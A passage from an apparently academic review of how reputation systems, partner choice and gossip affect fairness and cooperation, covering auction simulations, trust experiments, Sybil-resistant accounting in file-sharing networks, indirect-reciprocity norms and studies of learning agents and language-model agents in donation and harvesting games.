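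When agents had only one random candidate instead of three, more negative reports had no significant effect on the fairness measure. The researchers attribute this to agents without a choice wasting attempts on refusing bad partners. But refusals should have been rare, because an agent that cheats one time in five has a reputation of about 0.8 even if every victim complains, far above the minimum of 0.45.

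Picking the best of three candidates reduces the risk of being cheated much more. A random candidate is unfair 30% of the time, but all three are unfair only about 2.7% of the time. If reputations rank the candidates correctly, the risk that the chosen partner cheats falls from 6% to about 0.5%.

The researchers also tried treating a missing report as a mild complaint, since real customers often keep quiet for fear of retaliation. This made payoffs clearly fairer when negative reports were rare. The simulation favours this method, however, because its agents always reported good behaviour, so silence usually meant someone had been cheated. On a real site, many satisfied customers also forget to report.

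### Fairer, or only richer?

The area below the generalized Lorenz curve grows with the total payoff as well as with equality. Doubling everyone's payoff would double the area but leave the Gini index unchanged. The fair agents' total payoff rose with the reputation system, so part of the gain in area may come from efficiency rather than equality.

The published values don't quite match this area. They start at 1, when every agent has a payoff of zero, and level off even though payoffs keep accumulating. In one comparison they are about 0.85 and 0.78, while the total payoffs are in the tens of thousands. This suggests the researchers divided the area by its maximum for the given total, which would leave 1 minus the Gini index. The near-doubling would then be due entirely to greater equality. But they also use changes in the total to explain changes in the area, which makes sense only without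 that division. Reporting the Gini index and the total separately would have removed this ambiguity.

The simulation shows that fair agents learn to avoid cheats. It can't show whether reputation makes cheats behave better, because the agents' strategies were fixed. The comparison also leaves out the unfair agents, which suits a hypothesis about similar agents but means the result doesn't cover inequality in the market as a whole.

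Fairness also has a narrow meaning in a game like this. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that when identical agents play a symmetric game, their payoffs can differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects. The payoff gap therefore measures exploitation, not a preference about how to divide payoffs. The simulated traders never proposed a division either. At best, the reputation system spread honest trade more evenly among them.

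### A test with records from a real auction site

Agents in a real market come and go, so the researchers ran a second set of simulations using records from the largest Polish auction site. The records covered about 200,000 transactions by 10,000 sellers over six months. The researchers used them to set which sellers were present each day, but still had to simulate how honest the sellers were.

The results partly supported the hypothesis. As the probability of a negative report rose from 0 to 0.8, buyers' payoffs became more equitable and their total increased. Fair sellers' payoffs did not change significantly, which the researchers attribute to there being no dishonest buyers.

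Even the result for buyers depended on giving each seller an initial history. A seller's first five transactions changed its reputation but didn't count towards anyone's payoff. Without this initial history, the effect disappeared at every setting. The sellers averaged only about 20 transactions each, and most probably made fewer, because a few sellers did much of the trade. The test therefore excluded a substantial share of transactions, including the risky purchases from unknown sellers. The researchers suggest insuring newcomers' transactions until they have a record.

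Fairness also failed to emerge when unfair sellers cheated less than half the time, because their reputations were then too similar to everyone else's. When sellers cheated only inexperienced buyers, total payoffs hardly changed, but inequality among buyers rose sharply and the benefit of reputation was no longer statistically significant.

### Honest sellers whom nobody tries

Each simulated buyer saw only a few random sellers, so no seller could attract all the customers. Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, studied what happens when all buyers can choose the same seller. They put 336 people into groups of four "trustors", who acted like buyers, and four "trustees", who acted like sellers.

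In each round, one trustor could trust one of the trustees or nobody. If the trustor trusted nobody, everyone got 30 points. If the trustee honoured the trust, both got 50, but if the trustee abused it, the trustee got 80 or 100 and the trustor got nothing. Some trustors saw only their own past results, some also saw those of one other trustor, and some saw everyone's.

Sharing information led trustees to honour trust more often, but it also made the number of times each trustee was chosen more unequal. When the last trustee they had seen chosen had behaved well, trustors picked that person again 59% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The figure was only 17% in a version where trustees couldn't profit from abusing trust, so trustors were evidently copying others' choices because they feared being cheated.

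Trustworthiness alone did not determine which trustees became favourites. When two pairs of trustors couldn't see each other's results, a trustee popular with one pair was often never chosen by the other. Trustees who had done nothing wrong earned less because somebody else had been tried first. This is strong evidence against a general version of the fairness emergence hypothesis, because the unequal earnings arose among similar agents while the reputation system was working well.

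### Reputation and inequality in nine experiments

*The emergence of inequality in social groups* likewise predicted that visible reputations would increase inequality, because small early differences in behaviour would grow. In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, Tsvetkova (2021) tested this with data from nine experiments that other researchers had run for different purposes. She compared groups with and without information about people's past conduct. She measured the dispersion of payoffs by their Gini index, and their correspondence with conduct by the correlation between how often people cooperated and how much they earned.

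Her simulations suggest why payoffs can match conduct better even as they become less equal. If agents choose their partners, cooperators can shut out persistent defectors, who then earn far less, which raises the Gini index.

In the experiments with randomly assigned partners, reputation lowered the Gini index in seven of eight comparisons, which would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. When people chose their partners, reputation raised the index in ten of 23 comparisons, so it had no consistent effect. Correspondence improved in six of the eight comparisons with random partners, too few to rule out chance. With chosen partners, it improved in 12 of 15, but only after Tsvetkova left out eight comparisons in which nearly everybody cooperated.

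The result for random partners differs from that of the auction simulation, where reports made no significant difference when agents could not choose their partners. This may be because the simulated cheats cheated one time in five regardless of the effect on their reputations, while people can change their behaviour. People may cooperate more when others can see their record, and they may refuse to help someone known for selfishness.

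In the experiments with chosen partners, unlike in Frey and van de Rijt's, both sides also faced the same decision, and most people had a similar number of partners, so nobody could end up with all the trade. Tsvetkova warns that markets of buyers and sellers may produce lasting inequality. Limiting how many customers each seller can serve might prevent some of it, though buyers would sometimes have to settle for a seller they trusted less.

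### Why choosing partners can lead to proportional shares

In the auction simulation, reputation recorded whether an agent cheated. It could also record how an agent divides what it and others produce together. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, modelled this kind of reputation to explain why people in many societies think that those who contribute more should receive more.

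The population had 500 agents. Each was born with a random productivity of 1 or 2, which its offspring didn't inherit. When two unattached agents met, one was randomly chosen as the proposer. It had a fixed offer for each type of partner, which the other agent knew from the proposer's reputation and could accept or refuse. If the other agent accepted, the two produced the sum of their productivities per unit of time until they separated. Agents that accumulated more had more offspring, which inherited their offers and minimum demands with occasional small mutations. At the start, all proposers offered nothing and all agents accepted any offer.

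When finding a new partner was easy, the offers evolved to match contributions:

| Proposer and responder | Joint output | Offer to responder | Responder gets | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Low and high | 3 | 66% | 2 | 1 |
| High and low | 3 | 33% | 1 | 2 |
| High and high | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The shares follow from what each agent gives up by accepting an offer. Two highly productive agents make 4 together, and each is equally likely to be the proposer, so however they split the output, they average 2 each. A highly productive agent that can easily find another partner should therefore refuse any offer below 2, whoever the partner is. By the same reasoning, an agent with low productivity shouldn't accept less than 1. A mixed pair makes 3, so 2 and 1 is the only division both should accept.

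Competition to be chosen makes the agents more generous only up to a point, because a proposer that gives away too much would do better with someone else. This argument assumes that a pair's output is the sum of what each agent contributes. If a mixed pair earned a bonus, as Ada and Cleo did, both agents could get what they would earn with their own type and there would be some left over, and their alternatives wouldn't determine who should get the rest.

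Easy partner choice was essential. Partnerships lasted about 100 units of time on average. At the highest meeting rate in the simulations, an unattached agent waited about half a unit for an opportunity, so it could be choosy. At the lowest rate, the average wait would have been 5,000 units, ten times an agent's lifespan. When changing partners was this hard, offers stayed very low, and even proposers who had produced less than half of the output kept most of it.

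The result held when contributions differed in time instead of productivity. It also held when productivity could take any value between 1 and 2 and small neural networks set the offers and demands. In that case, each agent earned almost exactly what it produced. *Partner selection and emergence of the merit-based equity norm* (Takesue, 2017) presented a separate model of the same idea at about the same time.

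The mechanism rewards contribution but not power. In an earlier model, from *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015), agents differed in strength rather than in contribution, and strong agents ended up sharing equally with weak ones.

In the model of contributions, all agents have correct information about one another's offers. Anyone can also meet anyone else, whereas people in hunter-gatherer societies lived in camps and families. Debove and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. They also note that hunter-gatherers often share meat without regard to who caught it, and suggest that good hunters may be repaid later in other ways. They may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because almost any division could be proportional if enough later favours are counted.

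### Do people choose fair partners?

*Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015) uses an experiment to argue that partner choice can produce equal divisions if one takes account of people's alternatives. The paper responds to an apparent problem for the theory that partner choice leads to fairness, which is that people who compete to be chosen often become much too generous or much too selfish.

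Researchers have also studied what people look for in a partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) found that people preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but usually chose a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. Children may have different priorities. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* found that children avoided fair partners when fairness reduced efficiency.

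Partner choice can also increase inequality. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave people either 75 or 25 units a round and multiplied their contributions by either 1.7 or 1.3. Pairs divided their joint earnings equally. Some groups had assigned partners, while in others people ranked the four types of partner without knowing how any individual had behaved.

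| | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings, high on both | 33.6% | 51.8% |
| Share of earnings, low on both | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| Gini index | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The most advantaged people mostly worked with one another, and the least advantaged were left to do the same. Total earnings did not clearly differ.

The equal split explains much of this. If everyone contributed everything, two of the most advantaged people would earn 127.5 units each, two of the least advantaged would earn 32.5 each, and a mixed pair would earn 80 each. In Debove and colleagues' model, a less productive agent could still attract a better partner by offering a larger share. Nobody in this experiment could make such an offer, so people were rejected for having less.

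By the equity principle, the outcome is less unfair than the Gini index suggests. If the types sorted themselves completely and contributed everything, each person would get back exactly what they had produced, and the most advantaged would receive 42.5% of all earnings. In the experiment, the most advantaged received more than that, partly because people paired with them contributed a larger share of their units. But their endowments and productivity came from a random draw, so anyone who thinks luck shouldn't determine income would still object.

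### When a group can't get a better offer

Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions*, reached a much less hopeful result about proportional shares. Their agents belong to two groups that differ only in an arbitrary label, and they learn how to treat members of each group. Two agents first divide the work. An agent that does little, a moderate amount or a lot gets a payoff of 6, 5 or 4 from its remaining time. If the two do enough work between them, they produce 10 units, and each demands 4, 5 or 6 of them. If the demands total more than 10, neither agent gets any of the product.

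Only three of this game's nine stable conventions are equitable. In the worst, members of one group do little work and take 6 units, for a total payoff of 12, while members of the other do most of the work and take 4, for a total of 8. An agent in the hard-working group can't improve its position alone. If it demands 5, the demands add up to 11 and it loses its 4 units. If it works less, the project fails.

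In most versions of the model, inequitable conventions were more likely to emerge than equitable ones. Letting agents base their demands on how much work their partners had done made little difference. In Debove and colleagues' model, agents could refuse a bad offer because a better one would soon come along. In this model, once a convention is established, every member of the other group makes the same demand, so meeting someone new doesn't help.

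## How does reputation work without a central record, and whom does it treat unfairly?

Users of an auction site can all look up the same ratings, because one company collects them and protects them from tampering. The solar street has no such company, so House B has to rely on its own dealings with A and C and on what the neighbours say about theirs. Some neighbours may lie, and a cheat may move out and come back under another name.

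In the file-sharing network BitTorrent, a computer uploads to those that upload to it, drops those that don't, and occasionally tries a stranger. Each computer needs only a record of its own exchanges, but two users can trade only when each has something the other wants at the same time. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) cites a finding that over 80% of BitTorrent users went offline as soon as their download finished. They would have had a reason to stay if they could earn credit by helping one stranger and spend it with another.

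### Trust that passes through other people

Such credit depends on transitive trust, meaning that if Ada trusts Ben and Ben trusts Dan, then Ada trusts Dan to some degree. Stannat and Pouwelse (2019), in *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems*, designed such a score for Tribler, a file-sharing program. Each user keeps a chain of transaction records, and both parties to a transaction sign its record. A user can still show different versions of the chain to different people, but the others can detect the mismatch and refuse to deal with that user again.

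Suppose four users, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, swap files. On balance, Ada has received 6 gigabytes from Ben and 2 from Cleo; Ben has received 3 from Cleo and 3 from Dan; Cleo has received 5 from Dan; and Dan has received nothing.

To score the others from Ada's point of view, imagine a walker who starts at Ada and keeps moving from one user to someone who has helped that user, choosing among the helpers in proportion to what they gave. After each visit, the walker continues with probability c and otherwise goes back to Ada. It always goes back from Dan, who has no helpers. A user's score is their share of all the walker's visits in the long run. For everyone except Ada, that is

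π(i) = c × Σⱼ π(j) × w(j, i)/W(j),

where π(j) is user j's score, w(j, i) is the net amount that j has received from i, and W(j) is the net amount that j has received from all helpers together. Ada's own score is whatever is left when the others' scores are subtracted from 1.

With c = 0.5, every 100 visits to Ada lead to 37.5 visits to Ben and 12.5 to Cleo. The walker continues from half of its visits to Ben, going equally often to Cleo and Dan, which brings Cleo's total to 21.9. Half of the visits to Cleo also lead to Dan, who gets 20.3 in all. Each person's score is their number of visits divided by the total, 179.7.

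| | Gave Ada | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Dan | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Dan has never sent Ada anything, but with c = 0.8 she trusts him almost as much as Ben. Stannat and Pouwelse want trust to fade quickly with distance, which calls for a lower c. They give c as the probability of restarting in one formula and of continuing in another, so anyone who implements the score has to pick one meaning. A program can estimate the scores by simulating many walks and counting visits, and update them as new records arrive. Ben would get a different ranking from the same records because his walks would start with his own helpers.

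### False reports

Tribler's earlier system, BarterCast, relied on voluntary reports instead of signed records. Ada's score for Ben was the largest amount that could flow from him to her along the reported transfers, minus the largest amount that could flow from her to him. A chain of transfers can carry only as much as its smallest transfer, so nobody could gain more credit through Cleo than Cleo had earned with Ada. If two users reported different amounts for the same transfer, BarterCast used the higher one.

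Seuken and colleagues showed that a user could easily exploit this. Suppose three people have each sent Ada 10 gigabytes, and Ben has done nothing. If Ben claims to have sent 10 gigabytes to each of those three, his score rises from 0 to 30. None of them contradicts him, because they have no transaction with him to report. A user's best policy under BarterCast was always to claim infinite work done and none received.

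Their alternative, Drop-Edge, discards some of the evidence. When several users want Ada's help at once, she ignores everything that any of them has reported and scores them only on her own experience and the reports of others. Ben therefore cannot improve his chances with Ada by lying. The cost is that Drop-Edge loses transfers between two candidates, since it ignores both their reports. With m randomly chosen candidates among n users, the other party to a candidate's transfer is also a candidate with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1), so on average the mechanism keeps

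1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1)

of a candidate's net contribution. For 5 candidates among 100 users that is 96%, and for 50 among 100,000 it is over 99.95%.

In simulations with 100 users, half worked in every round and half only in every other round. When a tenth of users lied about their work, the liars got about three times as much service as the others under BarterCast, and more than five times as much if a central server passed on the reports. Liars gained more with the server because it sent their false reports to everyone at once. Under Drop-Edge, users who did twice as much work ended up with twice as much service, as the equity principle requires. When nobody lied, Drop-Edge was less efficient than BarterCast, but by under 5%.

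### False names

In a Sybil attack, one agent creates and controls several identities. Signatures stop Ben from forging a record of a transfer from Cleo, but he can still invent a user called Eve and sign transfer records for both himself and her.

Suppose Ben records 54 gigabytes received from Eve. In the random walk with c = 0.5, Eve's score is then 0.10, while Cleo's falls to 0.08 and Dan's to 0.04. Eve has never sent anyone a file but now ranks above two people who have. Ben can inflate scores this way only to a limited extent, because the walker can reach Eve only through him. However many names he invents, together they get at most one visit on average for each time the walker arrives at Ben from a real user. But Eve's score doesn't fall when she takes files from Ada, so she can keep taking them.

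Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, asked whether any scoring mechanism could prevent this. They considered mechanisms that ignore users' names and in which users without transactions don't affect anyone's score. They even allowed a trusted centre to collect the reports, as long as it couldn't check them. Their answer depends on how far trust can spread:

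- With strong transitive trust, Ben can earn enough trust to recommend any number of helpers, each of whom then gets work from Ada. If lying about others also never pays, Ben can always gain an unlimited amount from a fixed amount of work.
- With weak transitive trust, Ben may be able to recommend only one. A mechanism can then keep his gains in proportion to his work, but it can't prevent him from gaining something.

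Ben can gain without limit by reporting help from invented people. Suppose he truthfully reports that ten people have helped him, and each of them gets a unit of work from Ada. Since names make no difference to the mechanism, ten invented people with the same reports would also get a unit each. A hundred invented people would get a hundred units, without Ben doing any more work.

Seuken and Parkes limit the damage by giving Ben an account with Ada. The balance rises by one for each unit of work he does for her and falls by one for each unit she does for somebody because of his reports. Once the account is empty, his recommendations no longer count. Until then, Eve can still get Ada to do some work for her while Ben's own score stays the same.

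To rule out even this small gain, a designer has to give up something else:

| What the designer gives up | How the mechanism works | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports as the best policy | Ben's score falls whenever someone he recommended gets work | Ben has a reason not to report Cleo's real help |
| Transitive trust | Everybody always has the same score | The scores reveal nothing |

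Credit networks avoid the problem by making anyone who recommends a user responsible for that user's debts. If Ben vouches for Eve and she takes 10 gigabytes, he owes 10 gigabytes himself, so he gains nothing by inventing her. This requires people to already trust one another enough to take on such debts, which neighbours on a street may do but strangers in a file-sharing network usually don't.

False names can also defeat rules that divide a payoff directly. If three houses share 1.2 units of power equally, each gets 0.4. If House A registers two extra names, it gets three of the five shares, or 0.72. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) proves a related result for allocating a single item. No mechanism that always allocates the item can make honest bidding the best policy, resist false names, and avoid concentrating the allocation all at once. The paper concludes that no Sybil-proof mechanism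 can achieve a non-trivial distributional aim. It leaves open whether much more would be possible if each false name cost a small amount.

Measures of fairness have the same weakness. If one house has 9 units and another has 3, the Gini index is 0.25. If the richer house splits its 9 units equally among three names, the recorded holdings become [3, 3, 3, 3] and the index falls to 0, although nobody has given anything away.

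### Newcomers and returning cheats

A cheat can also escape a bad score by starting again under a new name. Under Drop-Edge, a user who has taken 10 units from Ada and given nothing back has a score of −10 with her, while a user she has never heard of has a score of 0.

A group could respond by giving strangers nothing, but then honest newcomers would get nothing either. In the random walk, a newcomer has a score of 0 because no walker can reach them. If Ada helps only the highest scorer, a newcomer has to wait until no established user wants anything, or work for others without knowing whether they will help in return.

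Most systems therefore give newcomers some chance of being helped. In the simulations of Seuken and colleagues, users ignored the scores a tenth of the time and helped one of five candidates at random, so even an unknown agent had at least a 2% chance of being picked. Seuken and Parkes point out that if agents could freely create new names, one could exploit this by taking a tiny amount of work under each name and then abandoning it.

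Charging for new names discourages this, but the fee is hardest on people with little to spend, who may need the pool most. Swapping small pieces of work at the same moment, as BitTorrent users do, is easier on newcomers because neither side risks much. A newcomer can build a record without relying on charity, as long as it has something to offer at the time.

### Which acts deserve a good name?

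The scores described so far track how much someone gave. But someone may refuse to help out of selfishness or to punish a cheat, and a reputation system needs a rule for whether to treat these refusals differently.

This question is central to indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, and the two may never meet again. In a single round, the donor does best by keeping the money. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when a selfish agent would still give if donors and recipients swap roles after each round. Giving costs the agent c now and earns it b one round later from someone who has heard about the gift. If the agent values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, giving can be worthwhile when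 γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. This holds only if the game has no known end. If the agents knew which round was last, they would have no reason to give in that round, and therefore none in the round before it.

A social norm determines how others judge the donor. The simplest norms label agents good or bad and consider only what the donor did and whether the recipient was good. These are four of the most studied:

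| Norm | Refuses a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Helps a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Suppose everyone helps good agents and refuses bad ones, but 1% of intended gifts fail and observers get 1% of their judgements wrong. Let g be the fraction of agents in good standing. A donor who meets a good agent ends up good about 98% of the time under all four norms. After meeting a bad agent, the donor refuses, and ends up good 99% of the time under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but only 1% of the time under the other two. The fraction g settles where

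g = 0.98g + 0.99(1 − g) or g = 0.98g + 0.01(1 − g).

Calculated with a few more decimal places, g is about 98% with Simple Standing or Stern Judging and about 34% with Image Scoring or Shunning. Nobody in this population is a cheat, but under Image Scoring and Shunning, a few accidents give some agents a bad reputation, and everyone who properly refuses them gets a bad reputation too.

Stern Judging works only if agents agree about who is bad. If House B refuses C for cheating but House D thinks C is honest, D will judge B a cheat. Such disagreements are likely without a central record. One remedy is gossip, the exchange of opinions about third parties.

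### Gossip among language models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models would use gossip to sustain cooperation. They told each agent to pursue its own interest in a donation game where no pair met more than once. After each round, the recipient could send the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs each. They measured cooperation, and they also measured inequality with the Gini index of the agents' returns.

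| Model | Cooperation without gossip | With gossip | Gini without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Without gossip, three of the models had an index of 0 because all their agents earned nothing, so the score is not evidence of fair sharing. GPT-4o Mini is a better test because, without gossip, some of its agents gave and others took advantage of them. Gossip almost removed the resulting inequality. As in the auction simulations, though, greater fairness here mostly means less exploitation.

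Gossip also remained useful when some agents lied. When two agents always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else, the honest agents still earned more with most models, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number meant good.

However, every message reached every agent and all of them could read the full log, so they had a common record even though each did its own judging. A street with a shared message board could copy this arrangement, but Tribler's users could not, because they see only parts of the network.

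RepuNet, a 2025 system by Ren and colleagues, had already given reputations to language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues object that its population included altruistic agents from the start, which makes it a weaker test of whether selfish agents would cooperate. They discuss RepuNet as a route to cooperation and mention no result on fairness.

### Learning to manage a reputation

An agent that learns by trial and error has trouble seeing the value of a good name. If Ada helps Ben today, Ben praises her, Cleo hears of it, and Cleo helps Ada next week. Meanwhile Ada's remarks about Ben affect how others treat him, and so what he can do for her. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained an agent to trace these effects with calculus. The agent first fits models of how the others act and gossip, using only what it can observe, and then calculates how a small change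 in its own behaviour would work its way through everyone's reputation. The influence of agent i's reputation sᵢ on agent j's is

dsⱼ/dsᵢ = ∂sⱼ/∂sᵢ + Σₖ (∂sⱼ/∂sₖ) × (dsₖ/dsᵢ),

where k runs over all the other agents. The first term is the direct effect, and the sum covers all the routes through third parties.

In the main test, the learner faced one agent that always defected and another that gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner reached 99% of the study's benchmark payoff for full cooperation, while standard learning methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone. When no pair could meet twice, so that only indirect reciprocity was possible, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark, and it began to send the same gossip about everyone.

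Lin and colleagues' main results measure the learner's payoff and behaviour, not fairness, and some of that behaviour seems unfair. The learner could raise its income by praising the agent that gave more when praised. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against two agents that followed Stern Judging, it also learned to exploit partners in good standing. Honest cooperation may be only part of the best strategy for an agent that understands a reputation system well enough to profit from it.

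### How far should gossip travel?

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, varied the range of gossip. When one agent sees another behave well or badly, it updates its opinion to

new opinion = α × old opinion + (1 − α) × observation,

where the observation is +1 or −1 and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old opinion counts. It then averages its opinion with those of all agents within a radius ρ. With ρ = 0, opinions stay private, and with an infinite radius they reach everyone.

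Wu and Silva had 15 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random groups of five, and measured only cooperation in this game. The agents learned to defect without reputation but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it, whatever the radius. The radius probably made little difference because the groups changed every round, so each agent soon met most of the others.

In the other game, Harvest, ten agents gathered apples that grew back more slowly as fewer were left, and could temporarily knock one another out with a beam. Here the researchers also measured equality, as 1 minus the Gini index. Agents ended up with about 50 apples each without reputation and more than 110 with it. Gossip that reached everyone produced the most apples but the lowest equality. With private opinions or local gossip, equality was about as high as without reputation, and local gossip kept most of the gains in sustainability.

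Wu and Silva suggest that under global gossip, everyone attacks an agent with a bad reputation, so it is repeatedly knocked out and has little chance to recover. The data fit this explanation, since attacks were most concentrated on agents with negative reputations when gossip was global. Some of those reputations may have been undeserved, because an agent that saw no apples marked down every agent in view, including any that had held back while others stripped the area.

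The experiment was not fully decentralised, because each agent's reward included its reputation, which the program calculated by averaging the opinions of the whole population, even when agents kept those opinions private. The radius affected only what agents knew about one another. A real network without a central record would need some other way to make agents care about their reputations. Wu and Silva also assumed that all gossip was truthful.

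### When a good name brings too much work

A good reputation can harm the agent that has it. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, simulated 1,000 agents that sent tasks to 100 workers, mostly choosing those with good reputations. One worker did good work 90% of the time. After a few customers discovered this, its reputation rose to about 0.8 and it received more requests than it could finish on time. Its work was still good, but customers complained that it was late, and its reputation fell to about 0.1. The worker took roughly 250 rounds to clear the backlog, after which new customers discovered it and the cycle began again.

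In the trust experiments by Frey and van de Rijt, honest people lost out because nobody tried them. Here an honest worker loses out because customers fail to coordinate, so too many of them choose it and then rate it poorly.

Yu's remedy, called DRAFT, lets workers turn requests away. For each type of task, a worker calculates

availability = V × reputation × value of the task − number of such tasks waiting.

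The worker accepts new tasks only if the result is positive and it has spare capacity, starting with the type that offers the most availability per unit of effort. V controls how much the worker values income over a short queue. With V = 1 and a task worth 5, a worker with a reputation of 0.9 accepts new tasks while four or fewer are waiting, but one with a reputation of 0.3 stops once two are waiting.

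Workers using DRAFT finished every accepted task on time, while workers who accepted everything finished about 24% on time. Yu measured fairness with an index that is close to 1 when the most reliable workers receive similar amounts of work. The index stayed between 0.996 and 0.999 under DRAFT and varied erratically without it. Total welfare also rose, so fairness and efficiency did not conflict here. If V was too high, workers accepted too much and the congestion returned.

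The index covers only the most reliable workers, so it doesn't show how newcomers fared. Newcomers may benefit when popular workers turn customers away, but in the simulation a customer whose request was rejected tried again later, and looked for workers at random only 15% of the time.

### When group membership affects judgement

A reputation system can also treat people differently because of who they are. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) mention a field experiment on Airbnb in which hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. They use a model to study when such bias can last and which norms prevent it.

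The population is split into a majority group of 90% and a minority group of 10% that differ only in their labels. Agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and everyone can see everyone's reputation. A norm now has two parts, one for judging acts within a group and one for acts between groups. Each part labels four situations good or bad, as in the table of norms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. An agent's strategy specifies whether it helps good and bad members of its own group and good and bad members of the other. Each group therefore has 16 possible strategies, and there are 256 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group.

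For each combination, Smit and Santos calculated the reputations that would result in the long run and the average payoff of group i:

Uᵢ = Σⱼ P(i meets j) × [b × P(j helps i) − c × P(i helps j)],

where j runs over both groups. A combination is stable if a few agents in either group who tried another strategy would earn less than the rest of their group. Smit and Santos scored cooperation as the probability that a donor helps in a random encounter, and fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

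The cooperation and fairness scores can be far apart. In one kind of stable outcome, the majority helps only its own members and the minority helps nobody. Ignoring errors, donors then help in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of encounters, but the majority earns 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 3.6 per encounter and the minority earns nothing. This outcome would look like a success if only cooperation were measured, but its fairness score is 0.

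The majority has most of the power because it is larger. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, who meet one another in only a tenth of their encounters. A minority that always defects can't prevent cooperation within the majority. But if everyone in one group ignores labels, discrimination by the other group isn't stable.

Norms that ignored group labels produced fair outcomes, but not always cooperative ones. Norms that treated the groups differently could lead to the outcome above, but some of them supported high cooperation and equal treatment. All the norms that did best on both cooperation and fairness used Stern Judging or Simple Standing for acts within a group and for acts between groups, though not necessarily the same one for both.

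When Smit and Santos combined well-known norms, cooperation stayed high as long as one of these two governed acts within groups, even if a harsher or cruder norm governed acts between them. The earlier calculation for a single population helps to explain why. If all agents help only those in good standing, with Stern Judging within groups and Shunning between them, about 98% of the majority and 96% of the minority end up in good standing. Shunning does little damage because agents seldom meet anyone in bad standing. If the norms are swapped, only about 84% of the majority are in good standing, compared with 98% of the minority, because majority members mostly meet one another and Shunning governs those encounters.

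To test whether agents would reach a stable outcome, Smit and Santos also simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that learned from experience, for 250,000 encounters in each of 50 runs. Each agent kept a running estimate of the payoff from helping and from refusing in each situation. Helping immediately lowered the estimate for helping. Any help the agent later received counted towards its most recent choice as a donor, whether or not that choice had led to the help.

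Under these conditions, some norms that had done well in the mathematical model produced less cooperation, less fairness or both, even when Smit and Santos raised the benefit of helping to ten times its cost. Stern Judging and its close variants lost very little. Smit and Santos conclude that learning agents need a strict norm. However, the agents also tried random actions 10% of the time, while the error rate in the mathematical model was 1%, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. When the benefit was smaller, even Stern Judging often failed unless some agents started out helping everyone in good standing, regardless of group.

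The fairness score compares only group averages, so it would miss a single minority agent that everyone had wrongly labelled bad. The model also assumes that reputations are public, groups are fixed and agents meet at random, although people often prefer to deal with others like themselves.

Zhu and colleagues criticise Smit and Santos, along with older work on indirect reciprocity, for relying on fixed norms designed for one game. Their own language-model agents needed no such norm because they could explain in words why an act was good or bad. But the agents had no group labels, so the experiment can't show whether they would treat a minority equally. Free-form gossip may make bias harder to control, since a designer can remove group labels from a table of norms but not from everything agents might say about one another. Zhu and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, such systems could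 unfairly ostracise individuals or amplify biases.

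## How do learning agents and language models share common payoffs?

A household on the solar street could let a program deal with the neighbours. The neighbours might ask the program whether a division is fair, and the program would decide how much power to put into the pool. It could approve of equal shares, contribute nothing and still collect a third of the power for its household. So nobody can infer how the program will act from its opinions, or how the power will be divided from either its opinions or its actions.

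Agents trained by reinforcement learning try actions and do more of whatever has earned them rewards. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) placed such agents in an apple-picking game like Harvest, the game Wu and Silva used to study gossip. If agents picked every apple in a patch, none grew back there until the game restarted. Agents could also hit one another with a beam, which removed the target for 25 steps. The researchers measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index.

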